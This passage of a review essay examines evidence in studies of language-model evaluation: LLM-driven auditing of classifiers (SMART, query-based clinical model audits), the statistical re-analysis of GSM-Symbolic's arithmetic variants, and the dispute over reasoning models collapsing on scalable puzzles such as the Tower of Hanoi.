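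SMART's perfect score probably has little to do with statistics. Before proposing any hypotheses, it prompts the language model to judge whether the columns could plausibly be related to the outcome, and it can stop if the answer is no. This prevents implausible findings, but it could also make SMART miss a real fault that nobody would expect, such as one caused by a clinic that recorded weights in the wrong unit.

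### Objections and replies

A language model can have blind spots and biases. Rauba and colleagues reply that an expert can review the reasons SMART gives for its hypotheses, and that testing them against the data exposes the wrong ones. To test this, they made some of a simulated classifier's predictions random for either black or white people. When 5% of a group's predictions were random, SMART ranked that group as the weakest 98% of the time, whichever group it was, so it showed no sign of favouring either.

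This is good evidence that data can correct a biased ranking, but data cannot add a hypothesis the language model never proposed. Using several language models might not help much, because four open-weight models each proposed two to four of the five weaknesses GPT-4 proposed for the same dataset. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out bias.

Some hypotheses cannot be tested with the available data, because the subgroup is too small or the relevant column is missing. One of the datasets, on breast cancer, has only 116 patients. Rauba and colleagues suggest skipping step 3 for small datasets, or using the hypotheses to decide what data to collect. The second option is better, because without step 3 the hypotheses are only guesses.

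Background knowledge can also be wrong for a particular hospital or bank. Rauba and colleagues trained a classifier on British patients and used SMART to predict where it would fail on American ones. Hypotheses from GPT-4 alone did as well as those refined with British data. In both cases, an average of 8.35 out of ten were significant after correction. General knowledge carried over well here, but prostate cancer is much studied, and local lending rules might be a harder test. SMART also depends on informative column names. When Rauba and colleagues hid the names, GPT-4 could only guess what "feature_4" represented, and SMART found smaller accuracy gaps.

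The written report can also contradict the test results. In the published example on American patients, the table marks two of five hypotheses as unsupported. These are that the classifier does worse on patients with more than two other illnesses and that it does worse on patients with the highest grade of tumour in the data. Yet the recommendations include warnings of worse performance for both groups. According to the accompanying figures, accuracy was average for the first group and about 10% above average for the second. The table also counts a gap of one percentage point as supported, because the group was large enough (7,749 patients) to make so small a gap statistically significant.

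SMART works only on tabular data, but *GH-ESD* (2025) applies a similar method to images. It tests whether errors become more likely as images fit the hypothesis more closely, because a high error rate in a subgroup may just mean that the subgroup contains the wrong images.

### Audits by newer language models

SMART compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it can't detect a fault that the records share. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated such a case by training a network to predict deaths from brain haemorrhage on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. The network learned to underestimate these women's risk, and held-out records with the same omission would make it look accurate. GPT-6 Astra found the subgroup in all six runs where it could do calculations on the network. It looked for patients whose predicted risk was lower than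 their other characteristics implied, which requires no recorded outcomes. Seeing the network's weights gave it no advantage over seeing only the predictions.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran a larger experiment with real patient data. They trained eight models on records from about 11,700 stroke patients in a clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. A copy either underestimated the risk of one subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. The flaws were large. For instance, underestimating a subgroup's risk by one unit of log-odds turns a 50% risk into 27%.

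GPT-6 Astra could only query the models, and it audited each one three times. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of them. All three misses concerned the smallest reversal. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it for these three kinds of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for. The experiment therefore does not show how well it would find a kind of flaw that its prompt did not name.

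It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to meet the threshold, typically a small step in a model built from decision trees. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Even on the models without planted flaws, it reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. A program can check such reports with further queries, much as SMART checks hypotheses against data.

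Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra to list unexpected relationships that the unflawed models had learned, and tested whether these held in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of columns and 28% of a shorter list from an ordinary statistical scan. The scan had the advantage of listing only its strongest candidates. When Liu and Yang kept only the relationships that also held in the training data, the rates were 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the scan, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

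## Grade-school arithmetic: GSM-Symbolic and its statistical re-analysis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models on school arithmetic. They hypothesized that a model that has learned to solve a problem should still solve it when the names and numbers change. They concluded that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. Showing that all language models share a flaw is harder than finding one in a single medical classifier.

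### Fifty versions of each question

The questions come from GSM8K, a collection of over 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The tube therefore held 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. Because GSM8K is widely used, many models may have seen its test questions during training.

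Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test questions into templates. Each template had slots for the names and numbers, a range of values for each slot, and conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions. They checked ten variants of each template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models got right. Every prompt included eight solved examples.

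They also made the questions harder. One question is about the cost of a phone call whose per-minute price drops after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second price drop, and another also adds a discount on large bills. The last version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

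The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models. ("Instruct" marks a version trained to follow instructions.)

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma2-9B Instruct | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
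| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on questions with new names and numbers than on the original questions, and the median drop was 5.9 points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

These drops only weakly support a claim about all language models. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and o1-mini's rose from 93% to 94.5%. The models also cannot have been reciting memorised answers, because new numbers usually change the answer. Gemma2-9B Instruct must have worked out most of the variants it got right. Memorisation could at most explain why it scored eight points higher on the original questions. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered every model's score, which is stronger evidence for the claim.

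### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 observations

If a model answers 80% of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points. For 5,000 independent questions, it would be 0.57 points. But the 50 variants of a question all require the same steps, so they add little new information, just like extra sentences from a CheckList template.

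Suppose a model solves every variant of 60 templates and half the variants of each of the other 40, depending on the names and numbers. Its accuracy is 80%. Let pᵢ be the share of variants of template i that it solves. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures luck within a template, is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The variance of pᵢ, which measures how much the templates differ in difficulty, is 0.06. These values give the following standard errors.

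| Quantity | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Average on the variants, treating all 5,000 answers as independent | 0.57 |
| Average on the variants, allowing for the 100 templates | 2.5 |
| Drop from originals to variants, if they came from unrelated templates | 4.7 |
| Drop from originals to variants, comparing each original with its own variants | 3.2 |

Pairing helps because a hard template is hard in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the luck within templates:

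√[0.1 × (1 + 1/50) / 100] ≈ 3.2 points.

Almost all of this standard error comes from having only one original question per template. Even a million variants would leave it at about 3.2 points, whereas 400 templates would halve it. In this example, a drop must exceed about 6.3 points to be significant at the 5% level, and the median drop in *GSM-Symbolic* was 5.9.

Statisticians already knew all of this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the formulas for language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that accounting for repeated answers to the same question can more than triple the usual standard error.

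Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, were the first to re-analyse the results. They did not have the scores for individual templates, so they could not pair variants with originals. They found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. When they combined seven largely unrelated models, they found weak evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest).

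Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test, which gave significant results for most of the models they show. It compares the scores on the 50 sets with the score on the original questions, which it treats as exact. If the set scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 3/√50 ≈ 0.4 points, so even a two-point drop looks highly significant. But the score on the original questions also depends on luck, because it comes from only 100 answers.

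In a revised version of their paper, they reply that Ivanova and colleagues wrongly treat each answer as a coin toss. They argue that a pupil who has mastered school arithmetic but not algebra will get every arithmetic question right and every algebra question wrong, so the pupil's score should not vary. As evidence that models are different, they cite variants with new names but the same numbers, some of which Gemma2-9B got wrong although it had answered the originals correctly. These errors show that the model is inconsistent, and harder arithmetic cannot explain them. But they do not show that variants are harder than originals, because an inconsistent model will also solve some variants of questions that it first got wrong. The GSM-Symbolic researchers acknowledge that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

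### Templates as random effects

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again, which gave them the answer to every question. They then used a mixed model, a standard tool in psychology for experiments that use several versions of the same item. If p is the probability that a language model answers a version of template i correctly, then

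log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁V + uᵢ.

V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term uᵢ is the difficulty of template i and is assumed to follow a normal distribution. The templates are therefore a random effect, which means the 100 questions are treated as a sample from all the questions someone could have written. The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 against treating the sentences in an experiment as if they were the whole language.

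The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of changing the names and numbers, and e^β₁ is the corresponding odds ratio. For Gemma2-9B, the odds ratio was 0.43. If the model has an 80% chance of solving a question in its original form, or odds of 4 to 1, its odds of solving a variant are 1.72 to 1, a 63% chance. Its overall score fell by only eight points because many questions are so easy or so hard for it that the change makes little difference.

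Długosz and colleagues resampled the templates 2,000 times, much as the Multi-Bootstrap resamples training runs, to estimate how much of each result could be due to chance. They resampled whole templates because variants of the same template are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases for the same reason.

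The drop was significant for eight of the 20 models, but only for Phi-2 after a correction for the false positives that 20 tests can produce.

The other models may also have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama3-8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop missed the threshold (p = 0.078), even though Mathstral-7B's smaller drop of 6.9 points met it (p = 0.042). With 100 originals, the test is too small to distinguish a modest drop from none. Counting how many models scored lower doesn't solve this problem, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happen to contain easy numbers, every model will do worse on the variants.

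The new run also casts doubt on some of the published scores. For five models, the table in *GSM-Symbolic* lists exactly the same average and spread on the variants for the ordinary and Instruct versions, so someone probably entered the same results twice. Gemma-7B's published score falls from 50% to 25.6%, the largest drop, but Długosz and colleagues measured a drop from 48% to 47.7%. Llama3-8B's published score rises from 61% to 74.6%, but in their run it fell from 55% to 47.4%. These are two of the four models for which Ivanova and colleagues found a significant difference.

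### Harder sums or worse reasoning?

The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, but the original total was 62, so the template cannot produce the original question. Across the whole dataset, Długosz and colleagues found that the share of numbers below a given cut-off is up to 12 percentage points higher in the originals, depending on the cut-off. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the number of digits in the answers and judged the difference too small to matter.

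Both sides want to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. Ivanova and colleagues divide a word problem into two steps, turning the text into a series of operations and carrying them out, and count only the first as reasoning. An answer printed by Długosz and colleagues shows how errors in both steps can occur together. Given 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and a total of 238 toys, Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 correctly set up the addition of the first three numbers but got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, which is the wrong way round, and generated a claim that the question contained an error.

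Larger numbers affect some models more than others. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the chance of getting all three operations in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original numbers. That is a difference of 4.5 points, compared with the model's 5.9-point drop in *GSM-Symbolic*. For Llama3-8B Instruct, the difference was under one point.

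Długosz and colleagues added number size to their mixed model. They measured it as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. This sum grows by one when a number becomes ten times larger. It is about 5.1 for the original toy question and 7.4 for the version with 238 toys. The table shows the eight models with a significant drop. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no drop.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size |
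|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2B | 19 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Gemma2-9B | 69 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama3-8B | 55 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 31 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1 | 36 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

After adjusting for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four models: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B Instruct and Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1. On the mixed model's logarithmic scale, number size explains about half of the effect in Phi-3.5-mini and 40% in Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1, but only about a fifth in the two Gemma models. Długosz and colleagues say that number size "accounts for significance" in these cases, but it does not account for the whole drop. Their measure also ignores fractions, decimals and the kind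 of operation, so it may miss part of the arithmetic difficulty.

### Four other prompts

Długosz and colleagues then wrote the eight solved examples in the prompt in four different ways. The first version explained the solutions in plain words. The second also listed the given quantities and the quantity to find. The other two, one with such a list and one without, gave the solutions as short Python programs, so the model had to write a program and the computer did the arithmetic.

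For five of the eight models (Gemma2-9B, Mathstral-7B, Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B Instruct and Mistral-7B Instruct v0.1), the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts. If these models were unable to reason about new numbers, rewording the examples should not have helped. But the gap between originals and variants can shrink for different reasons. With the list of quantities, Gemma2-9B's score rose from 61% to 71% on the variants and by only three points on the originals, so the new prompt did help with the variants. Llama3-8B's gap shrank because it failed most problems of both kinds. It often returned an empty answer, and its score on the originals fell from 55% to 16%. Długosz and colleagues compare this to people doing badly when they have to do two tasks at once, in this case solving the problem and following an unfamiliar format.

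The three other models kept a significant drop with at least one new prompt:

- Phi-2 kept it with both prompts in words and lost it with both prompts in code. With plain code, its score on the variants was 66.6%, compared with 39.7% originally. Długosz and colleagues conclude that it can mostly work out what to calculate but makes mistakes with larger numbers. This is the best supported of their diagnoses, though Phi-2 also left many questions unanswered with the original prompt, which the change of format may have cured.
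- Gemma-2B kept it with plain words and lost it when the examples listed the quantities. They suggest that it has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. The evidence is thin, because the gap closed mainly through a fall on the originals, from 21% to 12%. Its score on the variants rose only from 10.9% to 14.5%.
- Phi-3.5-mini kept it only with plain code, and only just (p = 0.0495). In a set of 32 tests, that could easily be chance.

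Długosz and colleagues attribute the performance drops of Gemma2-9B and Mathstral-7B to patterns learned from the training data, because neither number size nor any of the new prompts pointed to another cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues had offered that explanation for language models in general. Even for these two models, it rests on ruling out other causes, and an unusual sensitivity to the prompt's wording would produce the same results.

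The re-analysis therefore replaces a single conclusion about a class of models with several tentative conclusions about individual models, and it also finds a fault in the test. It covers only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and leaves out GPT-4o, the o1 models, the harder questions and the questions with irrelevant clauses added.

### Irrelevant clauses in 2026

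Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did worse when irrelevant clauses were added, and that the drops were statistically significant. But some of the clauses may not have been irrelevant. In one example, a customer buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". A person might well think that the donation is supposed to change the answer. In another example, the added clause is clearly irrelevant. The question asks what Liam should pay now and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview answered with last year's prices.

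*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. On all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the clause in each question was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers". On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy dropped by between 0 and 2 points for all three models, indistinguishable from zero.

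This suggests that ambiguity caused much of GPT-4o's original drop, but the filter is a weakness. A language model may label as ambiguous the same clauses that mislead language models, and removing those questions would hide the failure. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would be a better check. The sample is also small. A 95% score on 117 questions has a standard error of two points, so a drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

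Researchers now use strong models to find faults in such questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) provides the templates in 15 languages. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 twenty variants of each question and reviewed every template on which it made a mistake. One question asked how much more likely one roll of a die was than another, but did not specify whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference. They also checked automatically that each template could reproduce its original question, which the toy template could not do. Their mixed model includes the templates as a random effect too. Among the open models they tested, those that reasoned before answering did better, and the benefit was greatest for small models.

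A model can have a high average on random variants and still fail on rare ones. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, searched for the names and numbers that give a model the most trouble. They scored each variant by how far the model's response was from its correct responses to other variants of the same template, then changed one name or number at a time to increase that distance. Performance dropped by up to five times as much as with random variants. The search shows that hard variants exist but doesn't measure how often a user would meet one, and some of them may just involve harder arithmetic.

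Mondorf and colleagues tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models, which are well behind current ones. Their main distance measure requires access to the network's internals, but a simpler one, which counts the differences between two written answers, works almost as well. For Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the simpler measure gave a wrong answer a higher score than a right one 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the main measure. People without access to a commercial model's internals could therefore run a similar search on it.

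## Logic puzzles: the dispute over the collapse of reasoning models

*GSM-Symbolic* changed the names and numbers in a problem. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, changed the size of the problem. It tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. A model that has learned a general method for a puzzle should also solve larger versions, because the rules stay the same.

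### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because models may have seen the questions in ordinary mathematics benchmarks. They used four:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: n red and n blue checkers in a row, with one empty space between the colours, swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
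- River Crossing: n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order by moving only the top blocks.

A simulator checked every move. It accepted any legal route to the goal, but one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens.

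On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero or close to it. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was almost perfect with five disks and collapsed at eight. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most were far below the token limit. Giving them pseudocode for the solution did not help.

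Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning, and that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers". They based this claim about reasoning models as a class on four models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extended the claim to language models in general in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM.

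### Long answers and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the collapse to the test instead. One objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, but one for 13 disks takes some 82,000, which is over the output limit. A model would therefore fail with 13 or more disks even if it understood the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those sizes.

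Length cannot explain the collapse at eight disks, though, because 255 moves take only about 2,600 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's paper put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list of moves after each step. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and the second version moves the calculation to an appendix and acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit. It argues that models cut their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". This may explain unfinished answers, but it doesn't explain the wrong moves, the first of which typically came after 40 to 50 moves with eight disks.

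The objection to River Crossing is correct. A boat for k people can take n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people with the larger groups, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, but they still counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. A test oracle that checks only whether the moves reach the goal cannot detect this mistake, because it marks every answer to an impossible puzzle wrong, including a correct statement that no solution exists.

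Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. The Decoder quotes Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, making a similar point. Chan sees the shorter chains of thought as a sign of good judgement, because writing out thousands of moves by hand is likely to cause errors.

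Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one is no evidence of reasoning. They compare a model that writes one to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. They are right that a model could produce a memorised program without being able to find the solution itself, but failing to list every move is still different from not knowing the method.

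Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote most of Lawsen's paper, and Lawsen later told readers that it was a joke, according to The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen's explanation that the paper was "intended as obvious satire". Marcus dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen's token estimate was wrong, but the rule about the boat is a mathematical result that other researchers had already established, so the fact that the paper was a joke does not weaken that objection.

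### The reply and a replication

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already fail with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Claude made its first mistake on that puzzle as early as the fourth move. Models also collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. These results are the paper's best evidence that something other than the length of the solution makes the models fail.

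Critics had suggested that pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi made no difference because models already knew the method. So for the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models pseudocode for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. They conclude that the models cannot reliably carry out logical steps even when they are given the method.

But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends. It does not list the right moves or give a rule for choosing them, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution, and may need far more than 24 steps. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether models can follow a known plan.

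Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with another reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials per setting. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each new request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had difficulty with only four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

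On River Crossing, the researchers used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini did well. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which can take at most three pairs across. The early failures that Shojaee and colleagues report therefore seem to depend on the model rather than reflect a limit of all reasoning models. With a four-person boat, Gemini also reliably solved a 100-pair puzzle that takes about 200 moves.

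That last result is less impressive than it sounds. With room for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so the main rule never matters. The hardest puzzle for Gemini had only five pairs and a boat for three, which can't get more than five pairs across. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and so is the number of moves.

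### A small chance of error on every move

A model could know the method perfectly and still collapse on long puzzles if it occasionally slips. Suppose it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of making T moves without an error is pᵀ. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, so with 99.9% accuracy per move the chance is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%.

With 15 disks and 32,767 moves, the chance of getting every move right is about 6 in a quadrillion. If a simulator rejects an answer for one wrong move, the model's scores would collapse even though it is equally good at every move of both puzzles.

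This explanation accounts for several observations. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the score can fall from high to low when only a few disks are added. The first error usually comes long before the end. Pseudocode for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't help because the model has already learned the procedure. A short program is easy to get right because the computer generates the thousands of moves.

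Occasional slips don't explain the failures on short puzzles. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model should complete the 11 moves of River Crossing 98.9% of the time and the 24 moves of Checker Jumping 97.6% of the time. The models that failed on these puzzles must have had trouble finding the right moves or applying the rules. In one chain of thought that Shojaee and colleagues print, Claude mistakes a legal position with just two pairs for a violation. Slips also don't explain why the chains of thought get shorter.

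Even in the Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move does not fit Claude's results. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so the score for eight should be roughly the square of the score for seven. Claude solved seven disks a little under 80% of the time, which predicts about 60% for eight, but it almost never solved eight. DeepSeek-R1's results fit better. It solved eight disks 18.2% of the time, which predicts about 3% for nine, and it collapsed at nine.

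Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant rate of independent errors fits poorly. They suggest that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. When the total error crosses a threshold, the model produces a wrong token. Because the errors are related, they tend to add up instead of cancelling out. If c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate, the simplest case of their formula for accuracy is

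a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

(The full formula has a second parameter, q, for the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong. Here q = 2.)

The table compares the two explanations for an imaginary model that solves seven disks 80% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 80% | 80% |
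| 8 | 255 | 64% | 33% |
| 9 | 511 | 41% | 9% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17% | 2% |

The right-hand column is closer to the actual results, with near-perfect scores on small puzzles followed by a sharp fall. But it still gives 33% for eight disks, so Claude's accuracy fell even more suddenly than this simple case predicts.

To test their formula, Raju and Netrapalli asked three reasoning models for the first c moves of a puzzle with ten disks. They labelled the disks in random order so that the models could not reproduce a memorised solution. They also supplied a rule for which disk to move, based on the move's number in binary. The position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed for long sequences, and the full formula fitted the curve. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated errors, not a failure of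 reasoning, cause the collapse.

Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, so a good fit does not prove that attention is the cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and fitted only when the prompt forced the model to use a particular procedure. Another of their experiments is more convincing because it changes the suspected cause. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place value before multiplying, which should make it easier to pick out the right digit. With the labels, Flash beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked without them.

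Shojaee and colleagues reject one version of the explanation by errors. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers removed this randomness, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed and did slightly worse. This is good evidence against unlucky token choices as the cause, but not against the errors inside the network that Raju and Netrapalli propose. Also, 25 attempts at the same puzzle amount to little more than one, because a model without randomness should give nearly the same answer every time.

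### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Later experiments separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and had them look up the words they were given and keep a running total. This needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet without thinking, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns.

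The error rate also rose during the task. Sinha and colleagues found part of the reason by inserting wrong totals into the earlier conversation. The more mistakes a model's previous answers contained, the more new ones it made. Larger models also showed this effect, but Qwen3 models with thinking did not. The effect can therefore help explain the collapse of models without thinking, but probably not that of reasoning models, unless mistakes within a single chain of thought also lead to more mistakes.

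They also measured how many steps reasoning models could carry out in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. The 18-fold difference among reasoning models suggests that the point of collapse depends on the model and can move as models improve.

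*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a thinking mode. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only one move and the resulting position. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

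If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes gives the right result with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ].

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong result is about one in a billion per move. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is about 0.1%, compared with near certainty without voting. This calculation assumes independent votes. The votes were not entirely independent, since one move needed 18 rounds, but the system made no errors.

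Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. So a move in a large puzzle is no harder than one in a small puzzle if the model has the strategy and does not have to continue its own long answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the puzzle into short requests, but without voting, so any mistake in 255 moves still ruined the attempt. Under either explanation of the collapse, the model could have the method and still fail. But the million-move run does not show that GPT-4.1 mini would have found the strategy itself, because the strategy was in the prompt.

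Testers can also find out what went wrong by asking the model for the position after every move. *LEAD* (2026) does this for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with the best strategy in the prompt. A wrong move from a correctly recorded position is an error in choosing the move, while a right move followed by a wrong position is an error in keeping track of the puzzle. In the original test, both eventually showed up as an illegal move.

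### After the proofs of 2026

Newer models still have trouble with long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle. It reports that performance collapsed sharply on the Tower of Hanoi and attributes this to errors that compound as the solution gets longer.

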